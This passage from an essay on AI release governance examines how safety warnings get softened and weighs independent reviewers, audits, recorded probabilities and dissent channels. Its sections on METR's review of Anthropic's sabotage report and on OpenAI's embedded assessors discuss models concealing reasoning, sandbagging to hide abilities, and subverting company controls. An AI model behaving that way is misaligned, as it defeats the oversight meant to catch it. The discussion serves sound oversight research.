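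Another argument for letting executives act alone is speed. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, waiting for the advisers to meet could delay the response. But this mostly supports letting an executive restrict or withdraw a model alone, since releases are rarely so urgent that a review would be harmful. A lab could let its leadership do so without consulting the advisers, but require their review before a release. Appendix B lets leadership bypass the SAG both when releasing a model and when restricting one.

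Companies also want to keep their options open in a market they can't predict. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to judge badly when he heard the Sirens. Flexibility is valuable if the executive uses it well, but optimism drift makes that doubtful.

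The best objection to a safety veto is that the people who hold it may bear none of the cost of delay. In the earlier example, a needless delay costs $200 million and a severe harm costs $200 billion, so waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. A reviewer who would take the blame for a disaster but feels only a tenth of the cost of a delay would veto every model with a risk above about 0.01%, which is ten times too strict.

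The executive's incentives are also distorted, but in the other direction. Suppose the company would bear only 1% of the harm from a disaster, or $2 billion, because most of the victims would be outsiders and the damages would far exceed what it could pay. An executive who considered only the company's interests would release whenever the risk was below $200 million/($200 million + $2 billion), or about 9%, a threshold roughly 90 times too high.

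The tenth and the 1% are both invented, and most executives care about more than the company's losses. Still, few companies could pay for a severe harm as OpenAI defines it. An overcautious reviewer is a real problem, but I expect the executive's distortion to be a larger problem in most plausible versions of this example.

### Separate safety authorities at NASA and in the US Navy

NASA has tried giving safety its own line of authority. Before the loss of Challenger, the manager of the booster project could waive a launch constraint on his own hardware. After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. NASA eventually settled on a looser version, in which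 engineering and safety officials report to headquarters through their own chains of command.

The arrangement faced a test in June 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against flying because foam might break off from small ramps on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station, so the danger was mainly to the shuttle programme. O'Connor and Scolese signed the launch papers with their objections noted, and Discovery came home safely.

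The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he knew exactly what the objection was and who held it, while the officials who launched Challenger had never heard about the engineers' recommendation. O'Connor and Scolese could not block the launch, but they prevented drift because their warning didn't have to pass through the managers responsible for the schedule. To prevent drift, giving reviewers a separate route to the final decision-maker may matter more than giving them a veto.

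A separate route doesn't guarantee a fair hearing, though. NASA still had its technical authorities in 2024, when colleagues berated safety engineers during the argument over Starliner.

In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. The Navy created the programme after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It certifies the systems that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface in an emergency. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. Better engineering presumably explains some of this improvement. Experts also agree far more about what makes a hull watertight than about what makes a language model safe.

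A lab could copy this division of labour without giving its advisers control of the business. At OpenAI, the SAG would list the kinds of release whose risk it accepts, such as access for vetted customers only, and the executive would choose one of them or hold the model back. The SAG can already propose alternative conditions for a release, so OpenAI would mainly have to make the list binding.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

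The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes some of this separation. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories must define who is responsible for the most serious risks at every level of the company. They can meet this requirement by assigning four roles:

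- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages these risks.
- Executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one other executive supports and monitors that work, and must not also be in charge of research or products.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the overseers assurance that the process is adequate.

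The third role addresses drift most directly, because the executive who checks the risk isn't the one whose product would be delayed. The fourth gives the board a source of information besides the managers it oversees. The Code also calls for risk staff to have enough independence and the right incentives to assess risk without bias. But it doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto, and in most companies that executive and the head of research will both report to the same chief executive.

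For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns the oversight role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so the directors may find it hard to oppose a release that the chief executive has already approved. OpenAI's section on responsibility doesn't identify the executive who monitors these risks without also running research or products.

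## Review by people outside the reporting line

Advisory groups and boards mostly work from documents that someone in the reporting line has already condensed. A lab can add a reviewer from outside that line, but the reviewer can easily end up signing the report without adding any information. To be useful, the reviewer has to see the underlying evidence, be independent of both the report's author and the executive sponsoring the release, and be able to reach the decision-maker without going through the same managers.

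The earlier calculation, in which 34% of the evaluators' warnings got through three levels of management, gives a rough idea of how much each condition matters. Suppose the lab adds a reviewer who would notice 80% of the warnings by reading the evaluators' notes.

| What the extra reviewer does | Warnings that reach the executive |
|---|---|
| No extra reviewer | 34% |
| Reads only the final summary | 34% |
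| Reads the notes, but reports through the same three levels | 52% |
| Reads the notes and reports directly, but withholds half of the bad news to please the sponsor | 61% |
| Reads the notes, reports directly and doesn't depend on the sponsor | 87% |

The 52% is a high estimate because it assumes the managers would consider the reviewer's warning afresh. If they softened it whenever they had softened the evaluators' version, the figure would stay at 34%. A sharp reviewer who reads only the summary might still help by asking how many types of attack the testers tried, but they would have to guess which question to ask.

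### Colleagues, invited outsiders and legal auditors

A lab can ask its own staff from outside the project to review a report. These reviewers know the systems and can start the same day, but they share an employer with the people whose work they are reviewing. Anthropic has a team for this, called Alignment Stress-Testing.

A lab can invite an outside organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, to test its models. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside testers have no bonus that depends on the launch, but the lab decides what they may see and whether to invite them back.

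An auditor required by law is harder to avoid, but the company may still be able to choose which one. That choice can matter a lot, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

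Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state regulator. Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

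1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The typical back-check came 10 days after the audit.
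4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported compliance with the pollution standard 29% of the time. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were presumably less likely than very low readings to attract the regulator's attention.

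Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The new arrangement raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

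Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its own reports under the other. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them and someone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

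The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system received all four. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, and they argue that the changes reinforce each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win more business without random assignment. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

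### What a lab could copy

Back-checks would be the easiest part for a lab to copy. Somebody outside the release team could pick claims at random from a safety report and compare them with the evaluators' notes, or rerun the tests behind them. Suppose 10 of a report's 200 claims are stated more strongly than the notes justify. Checking 40 of the 200, the same share as in Gujarat, gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If only one claim is overstated, the chance is 20%, so a lab should also check every claim the release depends on.

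Random assignment would need cooperation between labs. Several labs could agree on a list of qualified evaluators, even one with only four or five names, and have a third party draw from it. A lab could then no longer drop a reviewer for having been too critical.

A central fund could pay the evaluators, but they would still need the lab to give them access for future reviews. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its reviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the latest one.

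Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. Testing a second water sample gives a fairly clear answer within days, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A lab could reward accuracy only on claims that somebody can retest, such as how often a safeguard fails.

The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it had a record of punishing violations. Truthful audits probably reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on them. An evaluator invited by an AI lab is usually not backed by a regulator with these powers.

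### Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published in October 2025 with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an outside review by METR. The report considers whether the company's models might act against human wishes in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, and concludes that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

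METR saw much more than the public did. It read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of raw test data, and it interviewed key employees. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. The process still relied on Anthropic answering honestly, so a company that wanted to deceive the reviewers might have succeeded.

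METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but objected to several of the arguments for that conclusion. The main disagreement was over Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, which METR thought left out simple reasoning. A model might act on a bad goal with little deliberation and without writing anything suspicious, and Anthropic's tests would not make this obvious. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident in its monitoring.

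Anthropic had also cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that get around its training) as a sign that it was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. METR considered this barely any evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. They also disagreed about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic thought a scheming model would usually have little to gain from it, since people give weak models less to do. METR replied that such a model might hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

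An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. A list can shrink because the report improved or because the reviewer gave way. METR says the published report addressed many of its objections, but checking this would require drafts of both the report and the review. Anthropic also followed METR's advice to tell readers more about what some redacted passages contained.

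The review was a pilot, which Anthropic described as practice for obligations it might have later. It could not affect the decision to release Opus 4, which had been on sale since May.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic and METR have repeated this kind of review several times in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February, and then a revised version received on 3 March. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let METR read five passages that it had redacted from the public version. METR reviewed the report that included the survey of 16 staff members in the same way. METR (2026) published its original review along with an updated one, which covered the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

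METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the August edition of the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote about its pace of research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and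 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But one of the tests in the company's own policy is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the company thought it was to that threshold, or that it might already have passed it. An outside reviewer who had seen only the public version would have missed this too.

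### Evidence that reviewers cannot publish

On the same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on released and unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

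METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a good reason if the information really would help them, but outsiders can't tell whether it would. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

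The public therefore receives a conclusion without the evidence for it, a situation March and Simon described in 1958. This is less of a problem for a release decision, because a lab has no competitive reason to hide test results from its own chief executive or board. A lab could redact a review heavily for the public and still send the full version to the people who decide.

The terms have improved in some ways. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February report, but for the August report it could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-like access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

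### Reviewing a model before its release

METR did one of its reviews early enough to change what a lab did before a release. In 2025, before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could, to find out whether an attacker could push it past the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed their methods and made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group.

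OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR classed 6 as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out 5 of these and part of the other. In one, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test. The test mattered because it was the only one of four on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the expert baseline. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

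OpenAI only partly followed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the numbers, the reasoning or how it had registered them. METR could therefore check whether the tests were sound, but not whether the result crossed the thresholds.

OpenAI also set the scope. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. The review is still a useful model for others because the reviewers' objections reached the decision-maker's advisers while there was time to run the extra tests.

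A review shortly before release is too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the breach supports it.

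A late review can still influence the next report. In Gujarat, the back-checks came after the auditors had taken their readings, and auditors became more truthful partly because they knew someone might recheck their work. A manager who expects an outsider to later compare the executive's briefing with the evaluators' notes has a reason to keep the caveats in.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

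- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including problems that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
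- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

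Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. A warning about an unreleased model could therefore reach directors with the power to stop its release without becoming public.

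Under the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

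Transluce takes disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the board committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce reviewer and can reject someone over a conflict of interest, which is sensible for security but gives the company a say in who reviews it. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

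Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But whoever decides on the release should hear about the flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix.

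### Whether the access is what OpenAI promised

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing." None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

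OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak and two other safety employees. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

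The critics are right about the gap, since Transluce itself says it doesn't have employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the programme exists and still hold OpenAI to the larger promise, which seems fair.

The limits on conversation matter more for optimism drift than most of the other limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial. Apollo might most need to hear from an evaluator whose caveat was dropped from a summary, but that evaluator might also be the least likely to want a manager to know about the contact.

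### Auditing the decision as well as the model

Most of these reviews examine a model or an argument about it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would check the company's claims against confidential evidence such as governance records and staff interviews. They complain that readers of today's public information can't tell whether "negative findings were softened or withheld".

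The proposal describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do audits at either level.

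An AAL-1 audit could easily miss optimism drift, because an auditor who relies on the company's summary won't see what the summary leaves out. To find drift, the auditor would need the internal notes and drafts, which are closer to what AAL-2 calls for.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change, for instance after a major update. Boards and executives would get the full report even if the public got a redacted one. To protect independence, companies and auditors would disclose financial ties and use standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. The proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Gujarat's auditors already had to rotate and seek recertification, and many still filed false readings, which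 supports the emphasis on payment.

Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from more auditing. That is a reason to also adopt the paper's recommendation for a body that audits the auditors, not to reject the proposal.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, resembles earlier laws in California and New York but adds this requirement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later.

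The requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of such a company's revenue. It is also far below the $200 million cost of a needless delay in the earlier example, so the fine alone is unlikely to make an executive wait.

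Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a duty to "retain" an independent third party to audit compliance, so the developer hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. A developer could prefer a lenient firm, even though AI labs are much more visible than textile factories and an audit firm that approved a disastrous release would suffer for it. The law would be stronger if the state assigned the auditor or repeated some of the auditor's checks.

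A compliance audit can establish whether a lab followed its procedures, such as writing the reports it had promised, but a lab could follow every procedure and still send its executive a summary without the caveats. Whether auditors notice the omission will depend largely on whether they ask to see the earlier drafts.

OpenAI supported the Illinois law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also gave the company's support to two California bills. One would designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set independence and accountability rules for AI auditors. OpenAI would prefer the federal government to set such standards.

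### Too few reviewers, asking the lab's own questions

The same few organisations appear in nearly all of these reviews. METR, for example, has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies. That report isn't tied to any launch. The companies could choose which confidential details to disclose but could not veto publication. However, METR did not design the report to hold companies robustly to account.

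METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half people for 11 weeks. Doing the same twice a year at each of the 12 companies with a safety framework would occupy about 14 people full time. That estimate covers only one question, and people who can answer it could also earn a great deal of money at a lab. Cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors protect independence but make qualified reviewers scarcer.

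Even a well-staffed review can miss problems if the lab chooses the questions. Anthropic's sabotage report listed nine ways a model might do harm, and METR mostly assessed the arguments about those nine. Transluce will begin with the tests that OpenAI already runs. A similar review before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have found every test sound and still missed the sycophancy.

Checking a lab's claims is still worthwhile, because a reviewer can prove a specific claim wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building reviews around such claims, and warns that reviews may achieve little if their findings don't affect real decisions. A lab could also ask reviewers a more open question, which would take little extra work. Before they read the safety report, the lab could give them the model and the raw results and ask them to write down what worries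 them most. If the report doesn't mention one of those worries, the reviewers can raise it with the executive themselves.

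## Recorded probabilities and protected dissent

An outside reviewer usually arrives late and sees only what the lab allows. The evaluators who ran the tests already know what worries them, so a lab could also try to get their judgment to the executive unchanged. It could ask them to record that judgment as a probability that nobody else may edit, and let people who disagree with the recommendation send the executive their objections in their own words.

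### One question, four answers

Suppose a lab asks everyone involved in a release the earlier 90-day question of whether it will materially revise its readiness judgment. Each person writes down a probability before seeing anyone else's. The evaluators say 15%, their managers say 8%, the advisory group says 4%, and the staff who write the executive's briefing say 2%.

The odds of a revision have fallen from 15:85 to 2:98, a factor of about 8.6. By Bayes' rule, that drop is justified only if the people at the top have new evidence that is 8.6 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it isn't (counting a model as safe if the readiness judgment holds). Passing an extra test would be enough if 95% of safe models and 11% of unsafe models pass it. Each level only roughly halved the odds, so nobody in the chain would feel that they had changed much.

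The executive can ask the people at each level what they knew that the level below did not. The managers might have a good answer, such as that only vetted customers will get the model. The evaluators can then hear that reason and estimate the probability again. If they still say 15%, the executive has found a real disagreement.

People have to answer separately, because a manager who has seen the 15% will tend to stay near it, and an evaluator who knows that her manager expects 4% may lower her own figure. The lab also has to decide what people read before answering. If each level reads only the documents that normally reach it, the gap between the answers measures how much information those documents have lost. If everyone reads the evaluators' notes, the gap measures disagreement about the same evidence, which is more useful for the release decision. A lab could try the first approach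 on a few old releases and use the second for new ones.

### Probability words in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for decades. In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant about a 65% chance, but learned that a reader had taken the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

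US intelligence agencies now tie phrases like "unlikely" to probability ranges. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "remote" means 1% to 5%. Analysts must also keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence, since a 2% estimate based on 5,000 attempts deserves more trust than one based on a hunch. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 used a looser definition, in which "Unlikely" meant anything below 50%.

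Standard phrases would still hide much of the drift in the invented chain. The evaluators' 15% and the managers' 8% would both be "very unlikely", and the other two figures would both be "remote". The executive would see the wording change only once, even though the probability had halved three times.

Probabilities help only if the forecasters are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared about 1,500 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. They found that the analysts' calibration was very good and that their main fault was too little confidence. That is encouraging, but those analysts had no product to launch, and they could check far more forecasts than a lab's safety staff can.

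### Scoring the forecasts

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade probability forecasts. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Forecast of a revision | Score if the lab revises its judgment | Score if the judgment holds |
|---|---|---|
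| 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
| 8% | 0.8464 | 0.0064 |
| 4% | 0.9216 | 0.0016 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by recording what they really believe. On any single release, though, the most optimistic forecaster will probably score best, because most judgments turn out to be correct.

Because failures are rare, it takes many releases for the scores to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the true chance of a revision is 15%, the evaluators always say 15%, and the briefing's writers always say 2%. After 12 releases, there is still a 44% chance that the briefing's writers have the better average score, which happens if the lab has revised its judgment at most once. After 100 releases, the chance is about 3%, but most of the forecasters will have changed jobs by then.

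Scoring is not a practical way to judge forecasts of catastrophes, because the scores of a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 0.01% will differ by only about a millionth of a point on each release that goes well.

A lab can learn faster by also scoring forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether a safeguard will be running on launch day or whether outside testers will break it within a month. Twenty such questions on each of five releases would give 100 scored forecasts, though errors in forecasts about the same model would tend to be correlated.

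The lab also can't score a forecast that stops a release. If the evaluators give a 30% chance that a planned release will go badly and the executive holds the model back, nobody finds out whether it would have, so the evaluators get no credit for their most useful forecast. The lab could partly fix this by also asking the evaluators to predict what further testing will find, because it can check those predictions whether or not it releases the model.

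People may also shade their numbers on purpose. Suppose the lab pays each forecaster $10,000 multiplied by one minus the Brier score. A manager who believes the chance is 10% but writes 3% loses only $49 on average. An evaluator who also believes it is 10% but writes 25% to get more time loses $225. If everyone knows that the executive holds back any model with a forecast above 5%, many forecasts will come in at 4%, much as the false pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just under the legal limit. Scoring helps correct honest mistakes, but a launch bonus would outweigh these small penalties for shading. Showing the executive every individual answer instead of an average at least makes a shaded one easier to spot.

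### Betting on the company's own projects

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 15 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at around 15%. Some companies have run such markets for their own staff, which gives employees a way to contradict an official forecast without writing a memo.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials company. The markets beat the forecasts of the companies' experts, reducing the mean squared error (the measure behind the Brier score) by 25% in the best case. Their most notable flaw was an optimism bias at Google. The flaws generally shrank over time, and the traders who bet against them were experienced and successful.

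*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on Google's markets, found that new employees were on the optimistic side and that the optimistic bias was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Trades were also strongly correlated among people who sat within a few feet of each other. So forty employees in one office may provide far fewer than forty independent opinions, and a lab's staff may be most hopeful about a model when the company is doing well.

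A market on a confidential release would have further problems. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) list thin trading, weak incentives and traders with ulterior motives among the difficulties of corporate markets, and only a few dozen people may know enough about an unreleased model to trade at all. Employees can also influence the outcomes they bet on, so an engineer who had bet that a safeguard would fail would profit from leaving it broken. The companies in the study discontinued their markets, so forecasting more accurately than the experts was apparently not enough to keep the markets going. For most labs, a sealed list of probabilities would be cheaper and nearly as informative.

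### A second route to the executive

In the earlier calculation, three levels of management each softened 30% of warnings, and 34% arrived. Suppose the lab adds a direct channel from testers to the executive's office, where one person sorts the messages and also softens 30% of them. A warning now fails to arrive only if both routes lose it. The chance of that is (1 − 0.343) × 0.3, or about 0.20, so about 80% of warnings arrive. The share of releases reported as ready that are not actually ready falls from 14% to about 5%.

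This depends on the two routes failing separately and on people using both:

| Second channel | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| One independent filter | 80% |
| The filter is the testers' own manager, who softens both versions of a warning or neither | 70% |
| One independent filter, but testers dare to use the channel only one time in five | 43% |

Launch pressure can also weaken both routes at once. In the earlier version where half of all releases were under heavy pressure, each level softened 60% of the warnings about those releases, and only 6% got through. If the person sorting the direct messages feels the same pressure, adding that second channel raises the share that gets through to 44%. This is a big improvement, but more than half the warnings about the releases the company most wants to ship are still lost.

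A second channel also carries false alarms. Suppose the evaluators wrongly warn about one in ten of the releases that are ready. For every 1,000 releases, the number of warnings reaching the executive would rise from about 96 to about 225. The share that are false would stay at 29%, because the invented filters block true and false warnings at the same rate. Real managers can presumably tell them apart at least some of the time, so bypassing them would make the average warning less reliable. An executive who can't look into that many warnings will start discounting them.

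### Signed objections and anonymous polls

A minority statement gives dissenters a direct channel to the decision-maker and requires almost no new process. Any member of the advisory group who disagrees with its recommendation attaches a signed page to it, which nobody further up may edit. At OpenAI, the chief executive would then learn when the SAG's chair had overruled other members. NASA's safety chief and chief engineer did something similar in 2006 when they signed Discovery's launch papers with their objections noted.

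If people sign their answers, the executive knows whom to question, but everyone who wanted the launch also knows who objected. People who won't sign may still answer an anonymous poll. The lab could ask everyone who tested the model the 90-day question and show the executive the full spread of answers. Anonymity would also stop the lab from following up only with people who gave worrying answers, as Anthropic did with its survey. In a team of five, though, a manager can probably guess who wrote 40%, so the lab should pool answers from small teams.

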